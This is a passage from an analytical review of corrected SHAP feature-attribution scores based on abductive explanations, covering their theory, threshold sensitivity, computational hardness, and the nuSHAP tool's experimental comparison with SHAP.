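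The problems can persist for non-Boolean classifiers, although he claims in his slides that they disappear. That Boolean function outputs 0 on three inputs. Relabelling those outputs as 0, 2 and 3 gives the model four classes but leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, so the irrelevant feature keeps its score of −0.172.

The WAXp-based function $v_a$ gives a set the worth 1 only if it guarantees the prediction. The Shapley value under $v_a$ is the corrected SHAP score. It is 0 only for irrelevant features, for the following reasons:

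1. Fixing more features never breaks a guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. Without negative contributions, nothing can cancel.
2. If a feature is relevant, it belongs to some AXp. The rest of that AXp doesn't guarantee the prediction, so adding the feature contributes 1 and its score is positive.
3. If a feature contributes 1 to some set, the enlarged set contains an AXp. That AXp must include the feature, or the set would already have been a WAXp. The feature is therefore relevant.

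### The corrected scores on the earlier examples

A feature's corrected score is the share of joining orders in which its arrival completes a guarantee.

| Example | AXps | Corrected SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Létoffé's two features | {1} | $x_1$: 1; $x_2$: 0 |
| Both three-feature trees | {1} | $x_1$: 1; $x_2$ and $x_3$: 0 |
| Boolean function with the score of −0.172 | {2,3,4} | $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$: 1/3 each; $x_1$: 0 |
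| Four-feature decision tree | {1,4}, {3,4} | $x_4$: 2/3; $x_1$ and $x_3$: 1/6 each; $x_2$: 0 |
| Loan | {Age, Purpose}, {Credit}, {Bank} | Credit and Bank: 5/12 each; Age and Purpose: 1/12 each |

In the four-feature tree, $x_4$ comes before both $x_1$ and $x_3$ in a third of the orders, and it completes the guarantee in all the others. In the loan example, Age completes the guarantee only when it comes second, after Purpose, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Credit completes it in 10 orders, the six in which it comes first and the four in which it comes second, after Age or Purpose.

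The Deegan-Packel index ranks the loan features in the same order, but it gives Credit twice the score of Age, not five times. The three requirements don't determine which ratio is better.

### Why AXps and CXps give the same scores

The Shapley-Shubik score stays the same if one builds the game from CXps, as the comparison of indices showed. The characteristic function of that game is $v_c(S)=1-v_a(F\setminus S)$, which is 1 if changing the features in $S$ can change the prediction. In voting terms, $v_a$ is 1 for coalitions that can pass a motion, and $v_c$ is 1 for coalitions that can block it.

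A feature that completes the guarantee in one joining order contributes 1 under $v_c$ in the reversed order, so the two averages are equal.

The general theorem behind this, which Létoffé and colleagues present as new and applicable beyond explainability, is useful here but not new. It is the yes-or-no case of a classical result in game theory. Every game $v$ has the same Shapley value as its dual, $v^*(S)=v(F)-v(F\setminus S)$, and $v_c$ is the dual of $v_a$.

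Marques-Silva, Mencía and Mencía (2024), in *The Sets of Power*, also extend the construction beyond features to any property that a set keeps when elements are added to it. One of their examples ranks the vertices of a graph by how much each helps to form a set that includes or neighbors every vertex. They accept that some readers may find their observations plain, but point out that researchers in different fields keep rediscovering the same ideas.

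### Why the scores can add up to 1

For any model that isn't constant, corrected scores with exact matching add up to 1. They also satisfy the symmetry and null feature axioms. Biradar and colleagues' impossibility result implies that these scores violate minimal monotonicity, the rule that a feature's score depends only on the AXps containing it and can't fall when the number of those AXps grows.

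The loan example shows the violation. Suppose a simpler model approves anyone with a credit score above 700 and nobody else. The only AXp is {Credit}, and Credit gets a score of 1. If the other two routes to approval are added, {Credit} is still the only AXp that contains Credit, but Credit's score drops to 5/12.

The drop reflects a real difference between the models. With a low credit score, the applicant would have been denied the loan under the simpler model but still received it under the other. But Credit alone is sufficient in both, so it would be wrong to read 5/12 as meaning that it isn't. Corrected scores are therefore safer for ranking the features of one prediction than for comparing a feature across predictions.

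Biradar and colleagues left the Shapley value out of their framework, saying that it "does not aggregate abductive explanations", but it can under their own definition. They define an aggregator as a rule that uses only the AXps, and the AXps determine every WAXp, since a set is a WAXp exactly when it contains an AXp. The Shapley value does, however, fail their monotonicity axiom.

### Two different questions

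SHAP scores divide the gap between a model's output and its average output among the features, while corrected scores divide the number 1 according to how often each feature completes a set that guarantees the output. A homeowner who asks why a model values her house at 40,000 above the average wants amounts of money that add up to 40,000. Corrected scores can't provide these amounts because they add up to 1 whether the gap is 40,000 or 400.

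Corrected scores also have no sign. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with good credit or a high income, and the four combinations are equally likely. For an approved applicant with good credit and a low income, the SHAP scores are 3/8 for credit and −1/8 for income, while the corrected scores are 1 and 0. The −1/8 reflects that a low income makes approval less likely when credit is unknown, which the applicant might well want to know. That score would be a fault by the standard in Huang and Marques-Silva's survey, since income is irrelevant to this prediction.

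In their 2024 paper on voting power, Létoffé and colleagues argue that SHAP scores don't account for whether a feature is critical to a guarantee. They anticipate the objection that feature attribution needn't be modeled on voting power, and reply that SHAP's own characteristic function can give unsatisfactory results. That reply is partly circular, because many of those results are unsatisfactory only if relevance is the standard.

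The group has a better argument based on what SHAP's forerunners promised. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva quotes two statements by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. According to one, a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets 0. Whether SHAP scores break this promise depends on how one reads it. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ can't change the prediction while $x_1=1$, but it does change the expected output when $x_1$ is free.

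The other statement is that the scores reflect any effect a feature might have on the classifier's output. This is false even if effect is measured as SHAP measures it, by the change in expected output. Fixing $x_1$ changes the expected output whether it is fixed first or second, yet $x_1$ scores 0. This part of the criticism holds even if one rejects relevance as the standard.

SHAP scores can mislead someone who wants to know which features guaranteed a particular class, and relevance seems the right standard for that question. It is the wrong standard for explaining why a model's numerical output is higher than usual.

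### Sets that almost guarantee the prediction

A strict guarantee can be too coarse a standard even when the question is what secured a class. For example, a model with ten binary features might return 1 when $x_1=1$ and 0 when $x_1=0$, except that it also returns 0 when $x_2=0$ and the other nine features are all 1. In the instance to be explained, every feature is 1.

Fixing $x_1$ keeps the prediction on 511 of the 512 inputs that match it, while fixing $x_2$ keeps the prediction on only half of the inputs that match it. Guaranteeing the prediction requires fixing both, so the only AXp is {1,2} and the corrected scores are 1/2 each. The SHAP scores are about 0.49 for $x_1$, 0.10 for $x_2$ and −0.01 for each of the other eight features.

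The equal scores are defensible because changing $x_2$ alone flips this prediction, just as changing $x_1$ does. They are harder to defend if the exceptional input never occurs in practice, because the corrected score does not depend on how probable an input is, and $x_2$ would still get 1/2. Checking guarantees only against a sample of inputs would remove such cases, but the guarantees would then cover only that sample.

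Huang and colleagues also call such yes-or-no tests "too restricted", but their remedy, AxFi, doesn't help in the ten-feature model.

The CXps there are {1} and {2}, each with one minimal counterexample, so AxFi also scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 1/2 each. It does not use the other 511 inputs with output 0.

Counting every counterexample would put $x_1$ ahead, but it would also give credit to irrelevant features. In Létoffé's two-feature example, the counterexamples are (0,0) and (0,1), and fixing $x_2=1$ rules out the first, so $x_2$ would get credit. Counting only minimal counterexamples keeps the score of $x_2$ at 0.

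Another option would be to accept sets that keep the prediction with a probability of at least, say, 95%. Biradar and colleagues mention work on such probabilistic abductive explanations, which give up some precision to be smaller. Using this test as the characteristic function would bring back the cancellation that $v_a$ was designed to remove. In the ten-feature model, {1} passes because it keeps the prediction with a probability of 99.8%. Fixing $x_3$ through $x_{10}$ as well leaves only two inputs, one of which is the exception. The probability falls to 50%, so the larger set fails and some contributions become negative.

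None of these alternatives gives partial credit for all counterexamples while also keeping irrelevant features at 0.

### The threshold in regression

For real-valued outputs, the corrected scores depend on $\delta$. Létoffé's example with $\alpha=1/4$ has outputs −1/2, 3/2, 1 and 1, and the instance's output is 1. The scores are:

| Threshold $\delta$ | AXps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | {1} | 1 | 0 |
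| from 1/2 to just below 3/2 | {1}, {2} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/2 or more | the empty set | 0 | 0 |

The AAAI paper sets $\delta=0.5$ for this model. By its definition, an output of 3/2 then counts as similar to 1, which makes $x_2$ relevant and gives both features a score of 1/2. Létoffé and colleagues treat the two outputs as different, which is correct only for a smaller $\delta$. The slip is easy to fix, but it shows that a tiny change in $\delta$ can turn an irrelevant feature into one that ties for the highest score.

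Setting $\delta$ to 0 creates a different problem. In any linear regression whose features vary independently over intervals, exact matching gives equal corrected scores to all features with nonzero coefficients. For example, let $f=100x_1+0.001x_2$, with both features between 0 and 1 and the instance at (1,1). Any change to either feature alters the output, so the only AXp is {1,2} and each feature gets a corrected score of 1/2, whereas the SHAP scores are 50 and 0.0005. With $\delta=1$, the corrected scores become 1 and 0, which is more sensible.

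A positive threshold also undermines the claim of value independence. The paper's proof assumes that renaming the outputs leaves $\sigma$ unchanged. But converting a price from euros to cents multiplies every difference by 100, so the scores can change unless $\delta$ is also in cents.

The group chooses thresholds example by example. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues use exact equality for a model with discrete outputs and some $\delta$ below 1/4 for one with continuous outputs. How a model is used sometimes suggests a threshold, as when a lender treats valuations less than 5,000 apart as equivalent. Without such a reason, a user would need to compute the scores at several thresholds to see whether the ranking depends on the threshold.

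## Can the corrected scores be computed for real models, and what have the tests shown?

The corrected scores are easy to compute when the model is given as a truth table, which has a row for every possible input. With $m$ features there are $2^m$ sets of features to check, and the table has at least $2^m$ rows because each feature has at least two values. Checking every set against every row therefore takes time polynomial in the size of the table, as Létoffé and colleagues note in their AAAI paper. This rarely helps in practice, since a table for 30 binary features has more than a billion rows.

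For models in a more compact form, corrected scores can be harder to compute than SHAP scores. The AAAI paper proves this for deterministic decomposable circuits. These are networks of logic gates in which the inputs of an AND gate never share a variable and the inputs of an OR gate are never true together. These restrictions let one compute the probability that a circuit outputs 1 by multiplying probabilities at the AND gates and adding them at the OR gates. Marcelo Arenas and others used this method to compute exact SHAP scores in polynomial time.

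Computing corrected scores for the same circuits is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The advantage of a corrected score is that it is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. This also makes it hard to compute, because anyone who could compute the scores quickly could also decide relevance quickly, and deciding relevance is NP-complete for these circuits.

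The result concerns exact scores. Estimates with a small error may still be feasible, because they don't have to distinguish a score of 0 from a tiny positive one.

### A partial fix that reuses the SHAP tool

Létoffé and colleagues also built sSHAP, which estimates the similarity-based scores by running the SHAP tool on the similarity predicate instead of the model. This change adds almost nothing to the running time.

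sSHAP was tested on every possible instance of six small decision trees, 112 in all. A mismatch was counted when an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. SHAP produced between 4 and 15 mismatches per tree, 43 in total, and sSHAP produced none.

These trees were a favorable test for sSHAP because Huang and Marques-Silva had constructed them to show how class labels other than 0 and 1 distort SHAP scores, which is the distortion sSHAP removes. sSHAP doesn't correct the misleading rankings on Boolean classifiers.

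Létoffé and colleagues call a more extensive test unrealistic because computing exact SHAP scores is feasible only for very simple models. But counting mismatches requires knowing only which features are relevant, and this can be determined quickly for decision trees. sSHAP could therefore be tested on trees trained on ordinary data.

### How nuSHAP estimates corrected scores

The group's main tool, nuSHAP, uses a sampling algorithm that Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009:

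1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Fix the features one at a time in that order, each at its value in the instance, until the fixed set is a WAXp.
3. Give one point to the feature that completed the WAXp.
4. Repeat with new orders, then divide each feature's points by the number of orders.

An irrelevant feature never completes a WAXp, so its estimate is always 0. A relevant feature with a very small score can also get an estimate of 0 if it doesn't complete a WAXp in any of the sampled orders.

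Marques-Silva and colleagues set the algorithm to keep each estimate within 0.0015 of the exact score with a probability of at least 98.5%. The number of orders this takes follows from the usual normal approximation. A feature with score $s$ gets a point in a proportion $s$ of orders, so the variance per order is $s(1-s)$, which is at most 1/4. For a two-sided probability of 98.5%, the normal distribution gives a factor of 2.432, and the number of orders is

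$$r\approx\frac{2.432^2\times 1/4}{0.0015^2}\approx 657{,}000$$

Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids the normal approximation, gives about 1.09 million.

The guarantee applies to each feature separately, and it is loose when there are many features. Each handwritten digit in MNIST, one of the group's datasets, has 784 pixels. The pixels' corrected scores add up to 1, so the average score is about 0.0013, which is less than the permitted error. If nuSHAP draws the worst-case number of orders, 657,000, the actual error for a score of that size would be much smaller than permitted, usually under 0.0001.

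### Why nuSHAP checks a sample of inputs

Step 2 takes most of the computation. Testing every set in 657,000 orders of 784 pixels requires about 515 million WAXp checks, which would take 16 years at one second each. Fixing more features never breaks a guarantee, so a binary search would need only ten checks per order, but that would still take 76 days for one prediction.

Some kinds of model can be checked quickly against the whole input space, and Létoffé and colleagues note in their 2026 overview that one can then run the same algorithm on the model itself. Neural networks are harder to handle. Marques-Silva writes in *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026) that the first experiments on computing ordinary AXps for them date from 2019, with "no observable improvements since then".

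So nuSHAP replaces the whole input space with a sample of inputs and the model's predictions for them, an approach that builds on work by Martin Cooper and Leila Amgoud. A set of features counts as a WAXp if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features also has the same prediction. Checking this takes one pass through the sample and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

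Marques-Silva gives a seven-row sample in his 2026 slides. The instance is the last row.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four rows with output 0 differ from the instance on the feature sets {1,2,3,4}, {1,2,4}, {1,2} and {1,4}. The minimal ones, {1,2} and {1,4}, are the CXps. By duality, the AXps are {1} and {2,4}.

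Each corrected score is the fraction of the six possible orderings of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ in which adding that feature completes the guarantee. Feature $x_1$ completes it unless both of the others come first, so it scores 2/3. Feature $x_2$ completes it only in the order $x_4$, $x_2$, $x_1$, so it scores 1/6, and by symmetry so does $x_4$. Feature $x_3$ scores 0.

The two AXps have very different support in the sample. All three rows with $x_1=1$ have output 1. But the instance is the only row with both $x_2=1$ and $x_4=1$, so {2,4} counts as sufficient only because there is no other row that could contradict it.

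Suppose the model outputs $x_1$ and ignores the other features, which fits all seven rows. Then {1} is its only AXp, so $x_2$ and $x_4$ are irrelevant, yet nuSHAP would give each of them about 1/6. Their exact SHAP scores would be 0, because fixing a feature that the model never uses doesn't change the expected output. Computing the corrected score from the sample can therefore give irrelevant features nonzero scores, the fault it was meant to remove.

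The opposite error is possible too. If the model outputs 0 on the unsampled input (1,1,0,1), then $x_3$ is relevant, but it still scores 0 on this sample.

Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations from a sample may not fully match those from the model. This is hard to reconcile with their statement in the same paper that nuSHAP is "*guaranteed* not to mislead". The guarantee applies to the sample, as does the error bound of 0.0015, which covers only the error from choosing orders at random.

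Querying the model on more inputs can help. If it returns 0 for (0,1,1,1), then {2,4} is no longer sufficient, and $x_1$ scores 1. Marques-Silva says users can use the training data, sample the model as often as they like, or both.

Computing the scores from training data alone is risky when there are many features. If the features are binary, balanced and independent, each fixed value halves the number of matching rows, so about 12 values single out one instance among 3,000. Any such combination counts as sufficient, regardless of how the model uses those features. The problem is worse with continuous features, because a single feature counts as sufficient if no other row has exactly the same value. If this is true of every feature, the first feature in each ordering gets the point, and all the exact scores are equal.

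Marques-Silva and colleagues assume that users divide continuous features into intervals, and they also let nearby values count as equal. Either choice can change the ranking, as can the threshold $\delta$ in regression.

### How far nuSHAP and SHAP agree

The group compared the two tools on ten tabular datasets, with 50 random instances each, and on 20 MNIST images. They recorded the inputs that SHAP generated for each instance and gave nuSHAP the same sample.

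Those inputs combine values from the instance with values from the data. The iris dataset contains 150 flowers, but the average sample had 955 inputs. Since many of these inputs share several values with the instance, feature sets that are sufficient only by coincidence should be rarer than in raw training data. For corral and mux6, which have six binary features, the samples covered almost all of the 64 possible inputs, so the WAXp checks were nearly exact.

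The tests compared rankings using rank-biased overlap. This measure finds the proportion of features that two rankings share in their top one, top two, and so on up to their top five. It adds up these proportions with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so agreement on the top feature counts most.

The table shows the mean overlap when SHAP ranks features by signed score and by absolute score. The "chance" column gives the expected overlap of two random rankings, calculated from the same weights. Times are averages in seconds per instance.

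| Dataset (features) | Model | Signed | Absolute | Chance | SHAP time | nuSHAP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris (4) | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 (6) | decision tree | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| corral (6) | logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| adult (14) | logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| connect_4 (42) | nearest neighbors | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
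| spectf (44) | nearest neighbors | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| spambase (57) | nearest neighbors | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 (85) | boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| clean1 (166) | boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| dna (180) | boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (784) | neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

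On most of the large datasets, the overlap between the two tools' results is low but well above chance. On dna, for example, the overlap is 0.43 by absolute score, against 0.01 for random rankings. The conclusion in both the original paper and the 2026 overview that there is "essentially no correlation" between the results is therefore too strong for most of the large datasets. It is wrong for the small datasets, true of MNIST and nearly true of coil2000.

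The overlap measure's five weights add up to only 31/32, so identical rankings would score 0.97. With the four features of iris, the maximum is 0.94. This seems to explain why the overlap never reaches 1, which Marques-Silva and colleagues also find surprising. The highest overlaps in their results are 0.94 for iris and 0.97 for corral and mux6, so it seems that they didn't rescale the measure and that the two tools agreed completely on some instances.

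(The slides illustrate the measure with two rankings whose top five features are in opposite orders, and give an overlap of 0.42. That is the unweighted average. With the weights from the experiment it would be 0.12.)

The measure also penalizes ties. In mux6, two address bits select one of four data bits, and the selected bit is the output. If the decision tree has learned this rule, and the selected bit is 1 while the other three data bits are 0, the only AXp consists of the address bits and the selected bit. These three features each have a corrected score of 1/3. Their SHAP scores are 5/24 for each address bit and 7/24 for the selected bit, and no other feature has an absolute SHAP score above 2/24.

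The two methods therefore pick the same three features. But nuSHAP's estimates of three equal scores differ slightly by chance, and these differences determine the ranking. Depending on that ranking, the overlap can be as high as 0.97 or as low as 0.32, which is also the lowest value the group reports for mux6. So some of the measured disagreement may be noise.

### Running time

nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets, including MNIST, where it took 48.9 seconds per image and SHAP took 281.3. The comparison probably flatters nuSHAP, because it received its inputs and the model's predictions from the SHAP run, and its times don't appear to include the cost of producing them. The group also used only versions of SHAP that work with any model. SHAP has a much faster algorithm for tree models, which would have mattered for the boosted trees.

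Even so, the running times show that estimating corrected scores is practical once a sample exists, whereas computing WFFA can take minutes per prediction on boosted trees.

### Which scores serve users better?

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's scores were misleading in almost all of their tests. That conclusion assumes nuSHAP's ranking is correct. The two tools estimate different quantities, so they would often disagree even if both worked perfectly. The disagreement also reflects SHAP's sampling errors on the larger datasets and gaps in the sample nuSHAP relies on, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

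Showing which tool is more useful requires a task whose right answer doesn't depend on either definition. Biradar and colleagues used such a task when they tested for a hidden racial bias, and the same test would suit nuSHAP. If nuSHAP reused the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, it might also miss the disguised classifier's bias.

Experiments with people could test the two purposes separately. Researchers could show loan applicants the scores and ask which of their details must stay the same for the approval to stand. Corrected scores should be more helpful for answering that question. For a house-price model, researchers could ask how much each feature moved the valuation away from the average, and SHAP scores should be more helpful there. The group's experiments with nuSHAP measured only rankings and running times, and in July 2026 Marques-Silva still described the tool as a prototype.
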